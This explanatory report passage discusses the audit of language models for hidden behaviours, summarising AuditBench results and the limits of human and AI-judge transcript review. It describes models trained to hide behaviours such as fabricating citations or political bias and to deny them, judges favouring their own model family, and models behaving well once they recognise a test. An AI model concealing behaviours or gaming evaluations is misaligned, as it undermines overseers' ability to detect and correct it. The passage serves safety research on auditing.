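In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit it. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an audit succeeded if any of the ten guesses was right.

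The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone. With the best extra tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, which the tested model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%, so 42% of audits still missed the behaviour.

Access to Petri's transcripts lowered the success rate to 30.9%. The agents tended to follow up what Petri had found and explored less on their own. They did better on some behaviours, identifying a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Petri's standard instructions mostly cover a narrow range of dramatic situations, so instructions written for these behaviours might have worked better.

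The success rate also depended on how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. It was 22.2% for models that learned the behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training. Nobody knows which of these groups is more like a frontier model that develops a behaviour by accident.

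At these success rates, a clean audit is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour of this kind. Suppose that one new model in ten has such a behaviour and that audits never raise false alarms. After a clean audit with a 58% success rate, the chance that the model has it falls from 10% to 4.5%. With a 22% success rate, the chance falls only to 8%.

Repeating the audit helps less than one might hope because some behaviours are much harder to find than others. If every audit had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five audits would find 89% of the behaviours. But in one model, the agent using conversation alone identified a bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 audits, and at that rate five audits would find it about 28% of the time.

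AuditBench can't be used to estimate how often an audit would wrongly flag a normal model, because every model in it has a behaviour to find and wrong guesses aren't penalised. Its miss rates may also be higher or lower than those of real audits. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to instil the behaviours may leave traces that make them easier to detect, but a stronger investigator with more time than theirs might find more.

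### How much people have to read

The Petri pilot produced too many transcripts for people to read them all. Five auditor models each ran all 111 instructions on each of the 14 models, which produced 7,770 transcripts. A 15,000-word transcript takes about an hour to read, so at that length one person would need about four years of full-time work to read them all once. Anthropic says that having to read transcripts by hand would undermine the point of the tool.

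Time also limits these audits, because developers release models quickly. AISI says that checking for cheating delays its results, and that pressure to move fast may leave outside evaluators too little time to check properly. It also expects its current methods, which include manual review, to become less effective as models improve. Reviewers who read thousands of clean transcripts are likely to miss some of the few bad ones, as people do in other searches for rare cases.

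People still need to read transcripts because AI judges can make mistakes. A person found the 20 failures that Liu and colleagues' judge had missed. A judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades can at most halve the number of human labels needed, and Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges give higher scores to models from their own family. AISI has people review transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes, and Petri's developers advise users to calibrate the judge on a small set of transcripts that people have read.

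Both sides can be right, because calibrating a judge takes far fewer transcripts than replacing it. An auditor can have people read the judge's flags, or a sample of them, together with a random sample of the transcripts it passed. If they find no failures in 300 of these randomly chosen transcripts, the judge has missed failures in fewer than about 1% of the transcripts it passed. Reading 300 transcripts at an hour each takes one person about two months. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires 3,000 transcripts, which would take more than a year and a half.

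For rates much lower than that, human reading costs too much, and auditors have to rely on programs that detect the failure or on forecasts. They also need a new sample for each new kind of task, because Liu and colleagues' judge did well on one set of conditions and badly on another.

Reading more transcripts does not solve the problem of test awareness. If a model behaved well because it recognised the test, the transcript may show nothing wrong, and a careful reader would correctly label it clean.
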